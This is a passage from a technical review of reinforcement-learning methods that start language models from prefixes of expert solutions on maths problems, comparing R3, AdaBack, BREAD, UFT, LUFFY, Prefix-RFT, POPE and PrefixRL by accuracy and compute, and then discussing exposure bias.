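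Amani and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 1,024 examples, which taught it the format but not the rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning then never earned more than the small reward for correct format. AdaBack learned the task in under 700 iterations, while R3 took more than 16,000 to get most of the way, with a reward of 0.8, so the choice of cut made a more than twentyfold difference in iterations. Resets removed nearly all of a search that the model could not otherwise complete. Starting just before the last step lets the model try both values of its free bit after the same prefix and find that changing one bit changes the other.

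The differences are much smaller on real maths problems. MATH consists of competition problems, and DeepScaleR is harder. The table gives test accuracy in percent for Llama 3 models. R3 and AdaBack start from the base model, without fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Model size | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | R3 | AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 billion | 7.9 | 36.7 | 41.5 | 39.2 |
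| GSM8K | 3 billion | 63.7 | 72.7 | 74.2 | 73.3 |
| MATH | 1 billion | 6.4 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| MATH | 3 billion | 15.0 | 17.7 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 1 billion | 6.8 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 3 billion | 6.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 10.6 |

The fairest baseline is fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, because it also uses the stored solutions. AdaBack beats it by 0.6 to 2.5 points. Amani and colleagues trained every baseline until it stopped improving, so the table shows final accuracy but not how much computation each method needed.

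R3 may have done better on GSM8K because solutions there have one step per line, so R3 cuts between steps, while AdaBack cuts at arbitrary tokens. Neither ordinary training nor AdaBack gained anything when the model could solve nearly all the problems within a few hundred iterations, as an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama could on MATH.

### A prefix only after failure

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BREAD*, leave the model alone until it gets stuck:

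1. The model makes eight attempts from the bare prompt. If any succeeds, the trainer uses the group as in ordinary GRPO.
2. If all eight fail, the trainer divides an expert solution into ten parts and gives the model the first five.
3. The model makes eight new attempts. If all fail, the trainer lengthens the prefix, and if all succeed, the trainer shortens it, halving the range each time.
4. When a group has mixed results, GRPO updates the model on the continuations.

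The search may need three or four extra groups of attempts for one hard problem. It also runs on some problems that ordinary training would eventually have solved, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row. Even so, BREAD needed an expert solution for only 36.7% of the samples from NuminaMath-CoT, a large collection of maths problems, and 19.1% of those from MATH.

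With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on NuminaMath-CoT, BREAD reached 64.7%, compared with 53.7% for fine-tuning followed by GRPO and 47.5% for GRPO alone. A gain this large didn't appear elsewhere. On MATH, the same model reached 84.3% with BREAD and 84.6% with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 1.4 points over the best such baseline on MATH and 0.5 on NuminaMath-CoT.

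In the favourable case, BREAD matched the accuracy of fine-tuning and GRPO after a quarter of the training steps. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it saved about 75% of the computation, including the search. Rather than counting tokens, they assumed that every response was as long as the average expert solution. They add that BREAD's actual responses were shorter, which would make the saving larger.

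### Adding an imitation loss

R3, AdaBack and BREAD all mask the prefix, so the model never directly learns to write it. *UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) first tried masking too, but with a new schedule. The average share of the solution revealed fell smoothly from 95% to 5% over 300 training steps, and the last 200 steps used no prefix. This schedule beat R3's constant mixture. Liu et al. attribute R3's worse result to its continued use of prefixes at the end of training. But the new schedule did worse than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and for Llama 3.2 1B, worse than fine-tuning alone.

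They concluded that a single right-or-wrong signal per attempt teaches a model new things slowly, and added a likelihood loss on the prefix, like MIXER's but with a weight of only 0.001. The next table shows average accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5 models trained on arithmetic puzzles, MATH problems or logic puzzles.

| Model size | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | UFT |
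|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.3 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| 3 billion | 32.2 | 17.3 | 30.9 |

The small model needed to imitate the human text. The larger model did best without any human text, and fine-tuning on it before reinforcement learning nearly halved the model's accuracy. UFT's light imitation mostly avoided that drop.

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for a tree with B branches at each of H steps. On some problems, ordinary training must explore at least Bᴴ/4 leaves, while a version of UFT needs to explore on the order of B H⁵ (log B)². If we leave out the constants, UFT's bound is larger for the 20-press lock and becomes smaller at about 26 presses.

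BREAD's theory gives a reason to mask the prefix instead. In its model of reasoning, the learner must move from state 0 to state K one state at a time, while the expert jumps several states at once. The learner can't copy these jumps, so imitation teaches it nothing, but it can still start from the states the expert reached. Suppose K = 300, the expert takes 100 jumps of three states, and each attempt is limited to 4,500 moves. A learner that moves left or right at random reaches the goal from the start at most about once in 11,000 attempts. From one expert state, it reaches the next within 45 moves at least 64% of the time, so the backward procedure needs fewer than 200 attempts in total. Real models aren't this rigid, but Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 solutions from much stronger models. Its accuracy on a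 set of graduate-level science questions fell from 25.8% to 17.7%, and to 12.1% with longer solutions.

### Why unlikely tokens cause trouble

A trainer could also treat the prefix as if the model had written it and apply the ordinary policy-gradient update. To see what goes wrong, let π be the probability that the model gives a token, and A the token's advantage. The model computes π from a raw score called a logit. On average, the token's own appearances in training push its logit by an amount proportional to

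w × A × (1 − π)

where w is how often the token appears in that context, multiplied by any correction the algorithm applies. When the model writes its own text, w equals π. In a dataset prefix the token appears every time, so w is 1. For a token with a probability of 0.001, that makes the push about 1,000 times as strong.

A strong push is fairly safe if A is positive, because it weakens as π approaches 1. If the continuation fails and A is negative, the push strengthens as the token becomes rarer, because the factor 1 − π approaches 1. Each new appearance of the prefix then drives the token's log-probability further towards minus infinity. In ordinary training the push ends when the model stops writing the token, but here the dataset keeps supplying it. PPO's clipping limits each update, but not the total over many updates.

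*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* measured how training on prefix tokens affects gradient size in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only one attempt in eight began with a prefix, taken from a solution by the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Training on all of the prefix tokens still roughly doubled the gradient's size, from 0.13 to 0.27 for most of the run. Fine-tuning on whole solutions gave gradients 13 to 30 times as large as those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

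Prefix-RFT trains the model on only the 20% of prefix tokens where it is most uncertain about what comes next. Where the model is confident, it either already agrees with the demonstration or would have to reverse a firm prediction. Training on 50% or 80% of the prefix tokens worked less well, as did choosing 20% at random. With 80%, the model's responses quickly matched the demonstrations in length, but the model didn't solve more problems.

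Prefix-RFT also adjusts the strength of imitation according to how well the attempts do. It compares one attempt that begins with a prefix to seven that start from the prompt alone. If only the attempt with the prefix succeeds, it has a large advantage, and the chosen prefix tokens become more likely. If all eight succeed, the model learns nothing from the prefix. Imitation is therefore strongest on problems that the model can't yet solve. UFT instead gives imitation a constant weight.

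### The whole demonstration as an extra attempt

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, which uses whole demonstrations instead of cutting them. One of the eight responses in each group is a complete DeepSeek-R1 solution, and the model writes the other seven from the prompt alone. The demonstration is always correct, so its advantage is never negative, and training can't keep pushing down the probability of its rare tokens.

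Yan and colleagues ran into the opposite problem. They multiplied the update by π to correct for the fact that another model had written the text. This makes w equal to π, as it is for the model's own text, so the tokens the model would hardly ever write get almost no push. Training improved quickly at first, but the model then stopped exploring and ended up no better than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Their remedy changes the weight to

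w = γπ / (π + γ)²,  with γ = 0.1

For a token with probability 0.001, this raises w from 0.001 to about 0.01, which is still far below the weight of 1 in plain imitation.

Llama 3.1 8B's reward on a hard set of problems fell to zero under ordinary training but kept improving under LUFFY. So a model can learn from demonstrations without being reset, even on problems it can't solve.

### Do masked prefixes help at all?

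A 2026 version of the Prefix-RFT study compares more of these methods than the other studies do. All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on the same set of about 46,000 problems. The table shows their average accuracy, in percent, on six maths tests.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 |
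| UFT | 44.2 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 |
| Prefix-RFT, all prefix tokens masked | 45.4 |
| Prefix-RFT, all prefix tokens updated | 45.7 |
| Prefix-RFT, constant weight of 0.001 on the prefix | 43.8 |
| All eight attempts from one prefix, prefix masked | 33.8 |

With masking, the prefixes gave no benefit, and resetting every attempt, as DR-PO does, was harmful. The paper concludes that learning from the prefix itself is crucial. That may be true of its design, but neither masked version tests resets well. With one prefixed attempt per group, the trainer never compares two endings of the same prefix, and any correct ending scores above the group's average if the attempts from the bare prompt fail. When all eight attempts share a prefix, the trainer can compare endings, but the model never trains from the bare prompt. R3, AdaBack and BREAD compare endings of the same prefix and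 also train the model from the bare prompt.

The best evidence that masked prefixes can work comes from Amani and colleagues' GSM8K tests. Their 1-billion-parameter model was not fine-tuned on the solutions, yet it reached 39.2% with AdaBack and 41.5% with R3, compared with 7.9% with reinforcement learning alone. DR-PO also gained from masked prefixes, as did R3 in Xi and colleagues' tests, but those models had already learned to imitate similar text.

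The kind of demonstration probably matters as well. DeepSeek-R1 writes long solutions and checks and corrects itself along the way. A model that has never worked like this has to do so from its first line, and a masked prefix doesn't directly teach it how. The Prefix-RFT study's tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model suggest that the demonstrations needn't be especially good or numerous. The average score was 41.1% with the original demonstrations, 39.8% with solutions from a model of the same size, and 37.6% with 450 problems instead of 45,000. Reinforcement learning alone scored 30.0%.

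### Inside the response or in the prompt?

Prefix-RFT puts the prefix at the start of the model's response, and the model continues from the prefix's last token. BREAD's template instead quotes the prefix after the question in the user's message, and the model starts a new response. A trainer can add an instruction to continue from the quoted text.

In the landlord example, a model whose response already began with the eight human words could only add an ending, such as *scratch on the floor and I want it back*. If the prompt quoted those words instead, the model might continue them, repeat them first, or write a different summary.

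The theory of resets applies only if the prefix is part of the response, because the model then trains from a state it could reach by itself from the bare prompt. Quoting the prefix in the user's message creates a new prompt that won't occur in use, so any benefit depends on the skill carrying over to other prompts. Quoting also rules out the usual imitation loss, because the prefix is no longer part of the response.

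But quoting also has advantages. The model writes its whole response, so it gets some practice at openings, though with a good opening in view. It can also keep its own style throughout, which may suit a small model that can follow an expert's argument but wouldn't write that way. The results of BREAD and Prefix-RFT can't show which placement is better, because the methods also differ in their models, demonstrations and cut rules.

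### Comparing the methods at equal cost

Yan and colleagues provide the clearest comparison by compute. LUFFY used 616 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning used 1,040, largely because fine-tuning had made the model's responses very long. When LUFFY also trained for 1,040 GPU-hours, it scored 50.4% on the six maths tests, compared with 48.2% for the other method. The gap was much wider on three tests outside mathematics, where LUFFY scored 61.8% and the other method scored 44.8%.

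The Prefix-RFT study gives each method eight responses per problem, but this doesn't quite equalize computation because responses vary in length. Several of its baseline figures are identical to those in LUFFY's paper, so they probably don't come from new runs. Prefix-RFT still scored higher than LUFFY (51.5% against 49.2%) when the researchers sampled answers from each trained model five times, but repeated sampling doesn't measure how much the result would change if they retrained the models.

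Zhang and colleagues compared BREAD with a method that, like LUFFY, adds the whole expert solution to the group, but without LUFFY's special weights. BREAD was more accurate for the same estimated computation. They didn't compare it with R3, AdaBack or UFT, and the Prefix-RFT study includes neither BREAD nor AdaBack. It is therefore unclear whether BREAD's search for a cut is worth its extra attempts, given that AdaBack adjusts the cut for each problem without extra ones.

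## What do prefixes gain on problems a model cannot solve unaided?

Most of the models above already solved a fair share of their training problems, so starting from a prefix could save them little search. POPE and PrefixRL, two methods from January 2026, target maths problems on which a model fails more than a hundred times in a row. They provide the clearest test of the theory because a program checks the answers, so there is no reward model to exploit, and ordinary training gets almost no gradient from these problems.

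Problems that a model cannot solve unaided are common. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 32 attempts at each problem in a large training set and failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

### The shortest prefix that works

POPE, short for privileged on-policy exploration, has four steps:

1. The trainer keeps only problems that the model fails in all of 128 attempts, each up to 32,000 tokens long.
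2. The model tries each problem with several evenly spaced prefixes of a stored solution, such as a human-written one. The trainer keeps the shortest prefix that leads to a correct answer. If none does, the trainer picks a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. The training set contains every problem twice, once with its prefix and once as a bare prompt.
4. GRPO trains the model with eight attempts per prompt. The prefixes stay the same throughout.

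Like BREAD, POPE quotes the prefix in the prompt and instructs the model to continue from it. The model never trains on the prefix as a target.

The table shows accuracy in percent from the bare prompt. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions that were not part of the training. The easy problems are those the starting model solves in about 30% of attempts.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
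|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems, POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard and 256 easy, POPE | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
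| Fine-tuning on prefixes with the model's own correct endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

With only hard problems in the mixture, POPE leads by two points in pass@1, which could easily be chance. It leads by nearly ten points in pass@16, or about 25 of the 256 hard problems, which is a little over two standard errors if the errors are independent. The paper gives no error bars. The competition results are even less certain because AIME has only 30 problems a year.

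Fine-tuning on the full solutions left the model worse at both competitions than before any training. Qu and colleagues explain that human solutions are written in a very different style from the model's own reasoning. Fitting them closely makes the model memorise them and stop exploring, while stopping the training early leaves a model that can't write reliably in either style. The paper is unclear whether the two fine-tuning rows include reinforcement learning afterwards. In a separate test, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning solved barely more of the hard problems than reinforcement learning alone. Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY with the human solutions but couldn't get it to train stably.

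### How unsolvable were the problems?

The model had failed every hard problem 128 times, yet in the evaluation the same model succeeded on 0.57% of its attempts, or about one in 175 (first row of the table). At that success rate, it has a 48% chance of failing a problem 128 times in a row, so many of the "unsolvable" problems were probably just very difficult.

At a success rate of 0.57%, about 4.5% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, so ordinary training had some successes to learn from. This may be why it raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6% without any prefixes. Starting from 0.57%, even a perfect prefix could make success only about 175 times as common on average, though the limit is much higher for problems that the model never solves.

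Before turning to prefixes, Qu and colleagues tried three standard ways to encourage exploration. One was a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over next tokens. Another was a looser upper clipping limit in PPO-style training, so that rare correct attempts could have more effect. These two raised entropy sharply, but neither made more of the hard problems solvable.

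The third was to reward the model for pass@k instead of pass@1. This objective gives failed attempts part of the credit for a success in the same group, which keeps the attempts varied. With k = 4 and one success in eight attempts, each failure receives 43% as much credit as the success. With k = 8, each receives as much as the success, so the update doesn't favor the correct attempt over the failed ones. Larger values of k made the results worse. If all the attempts fail, there is no credit to share for any k.

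### Easy problems can block hard ones

In the table, pass@1 on the hard problems fell from 13.6% to 8.2% with 256 easy problems added and to 2.2% with 1,000. This is surprising because adding easy problems seems sensible, as the model could learn techniques on them and then combine these on harder ones.

Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of on-policy training to improve most where it already earns reward. In a simple model where a problem's success rate p depends on a single adjustable score, such as the logit of one token, the expected gradient on that score is p(1 − p). This is 0.21 for an easy problem with p = 0.3 and about 0.0057 for a hard one with p = 0.0057, so the easy problem's gradient is about 37 times as large. Because both problems use the same weights, an update that makes the model more certain of its approach to easy problems can stop it from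 trying the unusual first steps that a hard one needs. A prefix that raises the hard problem's success rate to 30% would make the two gradients equal.

Some of the drop may simply come from less training on the hard problems, which make up only a fifth of the prompts when the mixture includes 1,000 easy ones. In POPE's version of that mixture, a third of the prompts are hard problems, with or without a prefix. If every run lasted the 1,000 steps in the paper's list of settings, POPE also trained the model more on the hard problems.

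An experiment that trained the model on two problems at a time separates these explanations. The researchers paired one hard problem with an easy one that was either similar or unrelated to it. The two easy problems were equally difficult for the model and took up the same share of training. The similar one slightly sped up learning on the hard problem, while the unrelated one made it much slower than training on the hard problem alone. Fewer attempts at the hard problem can't explain this difference, so at least part of the effect must come from the shared weights. However, the experiment covers very few problems.

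Interference also appears in ordinary training. An earlier, anonymous version of the POPE paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, tracks the share of problems that a model fails to solve in 16 attempts. This share fell at first, then rose. After about 150 steps, the model could no longer solve some problems that it could solve before training, even as it solved others perfectly.

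In the 1,000-problem comparison, POPE's relative lead is much larger in pass@1 (14.0% to 2.2%) than in pass@16 (36.4% to 25.1%). Without prefixes, the model solved about a quarter of the hard problems at least once in 16 attempts, but it rarely solved them reliably. On AIME, where the model already did well, adding prefixes to this mixture made almost no difference.

### PrefixRL cuts the model's own successes

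*Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, a news summary of POPE, points out that the method needs problems with known solutions, which can be expensive to obtain. Setlur and colleagues avoid this requirement in PrefixRL by taking prefixes from correct solutions the model itself has found, perhaps in an earlier training run. They see this as a way to reuse past computation.

They first fine-tuned their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reason at length. They then chose 1,000 maths problems on which its pass@512 was zero, a stricter test than POPE's 128 attempts. They sampled from the model until it had solved every problem once, and cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The training set combined the 3,000 prefixed problems with the 1,000 problems without prefixes. The policy-gradient update masks the prefix, and the cut points stay fixed during training.

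In the strongest baseline, the model was fine-tuned on the same correct solutions and then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached this baseline's accuracy on the training problems without prefixes using about half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. With equal computation, PrefixRL's final accuracy was more than 45 percentage points higher and over three times the baseline's, which implies roughly 20% for the baseline and roughly two-thirds for PrefixRL. With Qwen3-4B, the lead was about 30 points.

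The results on new problems are harder to compare because the paper uses different baselines. On AIME 2025, the Llama model's pass@1 was 12 points higher with PrefixRL than with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, using equal computation. The paper also reports a rise from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT, without naming the baseline. Since this AIME gain is 23 points rather than 12, the baseline is probably the starting model or ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL also beat LUFFY on these tests.

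Several measurements suggest why the method worked. Fine-tuning on the solutions had concentrated the model's probability on very few options for each next token, so it explored little during later reinforcement learning. PrefixRL preserved most of the variety in the model's outputs. Its gradients were also larger and less noisy than those of ordinary training, partly because it generated fewer than half as many tokens per batch. Ordinary training improved results on a small group of problems and barely changed the rest, while PrefixRL improved results much more evenly, as one would expect if prefixes reduce interference.

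The solutions can come from a model other than the one being trained. Llama did about as well with prefixes from Qwen3-4B as with its own, and collecting them took less compute because Qwen solved the problems more often. Qwen gained noticeably less from Llama's prefixes, which also took more compute to find. A weaker model's solutions may contain fewer ideas that are useful to a stronger one.

### What the theorems assume

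PrefixRL maximises the sum of the success rates on prefixed problems and bare prompts. Setlur and colleagues prove that the best policy for this sum is also a best policy for the bare prompts, so maximising the sum does not require trading skill at starting solutions for skill at finishing them. They again assume that the stored solutions are correct and realizable, meaning that some policy the model could represent writes exactly those solutions.

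That policy succeeds every time on every prompt, with or without a prefix, so the sum is highest when success is 100% everywhere. Any policy that reaches this maximum must therefore succeed every time from the bare prompt.

This guarantee applies only to a perfect policy. Suppose training can reach just two policies. One solves 90% of the prefixed problems and 20% of the bare ones, and the other solves 60% and 40%. With three prefixed problems for every bare one, the first scores 3 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.9 and the second scores 3 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.2. The first policy would therefore be optimal under PrefixRL, although the second solves twice as many bare problems, which are the kind the model faces in use. A large network could perhaps memorise 1,000 solutions, so the realizability assumption may hold, but the theorem doesn't describe the policies that training produces before it reaches the optimum.

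Their exponential separation from ordinary training uses a version of the lock and follows from a bound on the chance of earning a reward. A learner that always starts from the beginning has at most an n/2ᴴ chance of earning any reward in n attempts at a sequence of H presses. With 100,000 attempts, that is less than 10% for H = 20 and about one in 10 million for H = 40.

The algorithm in the proof draws a new cut anywhere in the solution for every episode, while the one in the experiments uses three fixed cuts per problem, none of them in the first 40%. In a 20-press lock with cuts after 8, 12 and 16 presses, a learner that works backwards needs an average of 16 attempts at each cut and 256 from the start. That makes 304 in total, far fewer than the million or so needed without prefixes. But with 50 presses, the earliest cut would come after 20 presses, and finding those 20 from the start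 would take about a million attempts.

In the lock example, the practical version therefore reduces the exponent but does not remove it. POPE has a similar gap because it uses one prefix per problem. A language model may overcome this gap, since practice after a prefix can also change how the model begins a solution.

### Why the measured saving is only a factor of two

In theory, the saving can be exponential, while the experiments show a factor of about two. The two figures measure different things, so they are less contradictory than they look.

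The theorem compares a learner that has a correct solution with one that has none. In the experiment, the strongest baseline also trains on the stored correct solutions, so the factor of two is the difference between two ways of using them. The theorem doesn't predict how large that difference should be.

The theorem also leaves out the compute used to find the stored solution. PrefixRL's accounting includes this search, which can be a large part of the total. If each of the 1,000 problems takes 1,000 attempts to solve once, the search takes a million attempts. Suppose training then runs for 400 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight attempts per prompt, or about 410,000 attempts. In the usual approximation, generating a token takes two operations per model parameter, and updating on it takes another six. A training attempt therefore uses four times as much compute as a search attempt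 of the same length, so training uses as much as 1.6 million search attempts. The search would account for nearly 40% of the total compute, and more efficient training would not reduce the amount used for search.

A learner that has to find its own demonstration must therefore still complete the exponential search once. PrefixRL can save computation only after that first success. In a language model, the saving can still be large, because one success usually changes the model only slightly and ordinary training has to find many more. If an earlier run has already found the solutions, or people have written them, the new run doesn't have to search for them. POPE starts with such solutions, but the paper doesn't compare its methods at equal computation.

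Finally, the factor of two applies at the accuracy the baseline reached. PrefixRL went on to reach about three times that accuracy. The baseline was improving only slowly, so it might have needed far more than twice the computation to match that, or might never have matched it. The experiments therefore show at least a twofold reduction in computation over the best alternative use of the solutions, but they don't show how large the reduction would be over ordinary training at a high target accuracy.

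### Do other researchers find the same gains?

Later results are mixed. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on Qwen2.5 models, using 595 competition problems that the largest model had failed 64 times. The table shows average pass@1, in percent, on three other sets of maths problems. Results for the largest model are averaged over three training runs, and the others come from single runs.

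| Model size | Before | GRPO | PrefixRL | POPE | Off-context GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 26.8 | 27.8 | 28.4 | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| 3 billion | 22.0 | 23.5 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 17.2 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 17.9 | 19.4 |

PrefixRL barely differed from GRPO with the largest model and did worse with the smallest. Even on the training problems, the 7-billion-parameter model reached only 4.0% with PrefixRL and 6.8% with POPE, compared with 1.0% for GRPO. These gains are much smaller than in the original PrefixRL study, but Agrawal and colleagues didn't replicate that study closely. They gave every method the same prefixes, so their PrefixRL used one short prefix per problem instead of three long ones. The prefixes also came from textbook-style solutions instead of the model's own reasoning, and training lasted only four passes through the data.

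They argue that both methods train for the wrong goal, because the model practises with prefixes it won't have when it is used. To correct for this, they multiply the update by the ratio of the response's probability without the prefix to its probability with the prefix. On average, this scales the weight of a success by p/q, where p is the success rate without the prefix and q is the rate with it. If p is 0.5% and q is 50%, the weight falls to 0.01, so an exact correction would discard most of the signal the prefix was meant to provide. In practice, they apply the ratio token by token, which is much milder because a total ratio of 0.01 over a 500-token response averages 0.99 per token.

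In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) reports a clearer benefit from prefixes. Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard problems with long reference solutions by DeepSeek-R1. With equal training compute, the model solved 30.1% of similar new problems after GRPO, 36.2% after training with fixed prefixes as in PrefixRL, and 48.2% after training with a method that kept adjusting the prefix length. This method checks the average success rate every ten steps and changes the prefix length to keep that rate near 50%, giving harder problems slightly longer prefixes. Over the last fifth of training, it shortens all prefixes to zero.

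Adjusting the prefix length seems to matter more than shortening it at the end. Fixed prefixes with the same shortening at the end reached 38.7%, while a single adjustable length for all problems reached 45.3%. With a fixed prefix, some problems soon become too easy while others remain too hard. If this finding holds up, PrefixRL's factor of two may partly reflect its fixed cuts. The comparison excludes the computation the new method uses to measure difficulty beforehand. It also comes from a single researcher, who has not released the training code.

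The two follow-ups report different results for small models. Agrawal and colleagues found that fixed prefixes stopped helping as models got smaller. In Beliaev's tests, the adaptive method beat GRPO by 22 points on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by nine points on one with 4 billion. The source of the prefixes may explain the difference. A small model might continue a solution that spells out every step more easily than a terse textbook proof.

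Researchers have also begun to apply the idea to agents. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) adapts masked prefixes to coding agents by replaying saved actions until the environment reaches the chosen point. On household tasks such as cleaning and heating objects, *From Trajectories to Prefixes* found that a teacher's prefixes helped more when the agent also trained on them directly. But that agent already succeeded in 24% of its attempts before training, so the result is not about problems it could hardly ever solve.

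The models in the original POPE and PrefixRL experiments have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and their best scores on AIME 2025, around 62%, are far below the state of the art. A stronger model would solve many of these "hard" problems without help. Testing the same idea on it would require harder problems. Correct solutions to those problems may be scarce, and the model may need much more compute to find its own.

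## Do models trained on human-written contexts falter on their own text?

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each token of making a slip, meaning it picks a token that no competent writer would have chosen there. The chance that a 1,000-token response contains at least one slip is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The average response has about ten bad tokens if the model recovers from each slip within ten tokens, and about 368 if everything after the first slip is bad.

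Without recovery, the damage also grows faster than the length. A 100-token response has 4.9 bad tokens on average and a 200-token response has 18.8, nearly four times as many. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same reasoning into a formula for the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s, if each step succeeds with probability p:

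H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.999, it has an even chance of completing 693 steps without an error. With p = 0.9999, it has an even chance of completing 6,931. This calculation assumes that p stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. The researchers warn that real models break both assumptions.

Exposure bias could make p fall after the model makes a mistake, because teacher forcing gives it no practice continuing from its own mistakes. Resets could leave the same gap, since they also start the model from human-written text.

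### Two measurements that seem to disagree

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang et al., 2019) tested whether a model falters on its own text. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it write 20 tokens after two kinds of context. Both kinds began with 20 tokens from a real article. The next 20 to 60 tokens came from the same article in one kind and from the model in the other.

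On overlap scores such as BLEU, the continuations were at most about 1% better after human-written prefixes, and the gap didn't grow with prefix length. Human raters scored quality from 0 to 5, with an average of 3.61 after 60 human-written tokens and 3.59 after 60 model-written tokens. The averages for consistency with the context were 3.93 and 3.80, although inconsistent prefixes may account for part of that gap.

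The model also recovered from much worse contexts. When He et al. shuffled the words of the human prefixes, intact prefixes led to BLEU scores 6 to 10% higher than shuffled ones, but this gap shrank as the model wrote more text. They concluded that people had probably overestimated exposure bias, though they concede that a model that ignored its context completely would pass their test.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. If a model's average error per token on human contexts is ε, its total error over T tokens of its own text should lie between two limits:

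Tε ≤ total error ≤ T²ε

At the lower limit, errors don't accumulate at all. They gave GPT-2 (117 million parameters) 20,000 openings of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and had it continue each one to a length of up to 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia stood in for the human writer, and they measured the error at each token as the gap between the two models' predictions. The table shows how far the total error exceeded the lower limit.

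| How GPT-2 chose each token | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Ordinary sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| (Human text) | – | 0.03 |

Arora and colleagues describe the total as growing nearly quadratically, but it stayed far closer to the lower limit than to the upper one. An excess of 61% means 1.6 times the minimum, while the worst case at 512 tokens would be 512 times the minimum. The stand-in for the human writer may also have predicted poorly after very repetitive text, which would distort the first row's figure most.

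The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. The excess error grew roughly in proportion to length, so if it reached 39% at 512 tokens with ordinary sampling, it would have been around 5% at 60 tokens. He and colleagues found 1 to 3% at that length, with a different model and different measures. Both results are consistent with a small effect that becomes noticeable in long texts, especially when the model always picks its most likely token.

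Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity on human text, the usual training measure, correlated almost perfectly with the error per token on human contexts (0.9997), but only weakly with the error per token on the model's own text (0.40). A trainer who watches only the loss on stored responses could therefore overlook the model's errors on its own text.

### Newer models

Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards. Sinha and colleagues tested much larger ones on a task that needs almost no skill. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, and each turn it must add the number for one given word to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without writing out its reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 turns.

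To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy on new turns fell steadily. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, but they were no better at handling errors in it. The researchers suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation, and a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

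Qwen3 models that reason before they answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the correct result instead of the most likely continuation. But the software also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer to the old answers, so they may have avoided the earlier mistakes without learning to repair them. Deleting the earlier turns helped the other models too.

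Models find it harder to ignore a mistake in their current reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted unhelpful passages into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Some passages rambled, some answered another question, and some contained a wrong solution from a smaller model. When asked directly, the models usually recognised the rambling and irrelevant passages as unhelpful. But when the same passages appeared in their own reasoning, the models often continued from them, and accuracy dropped.

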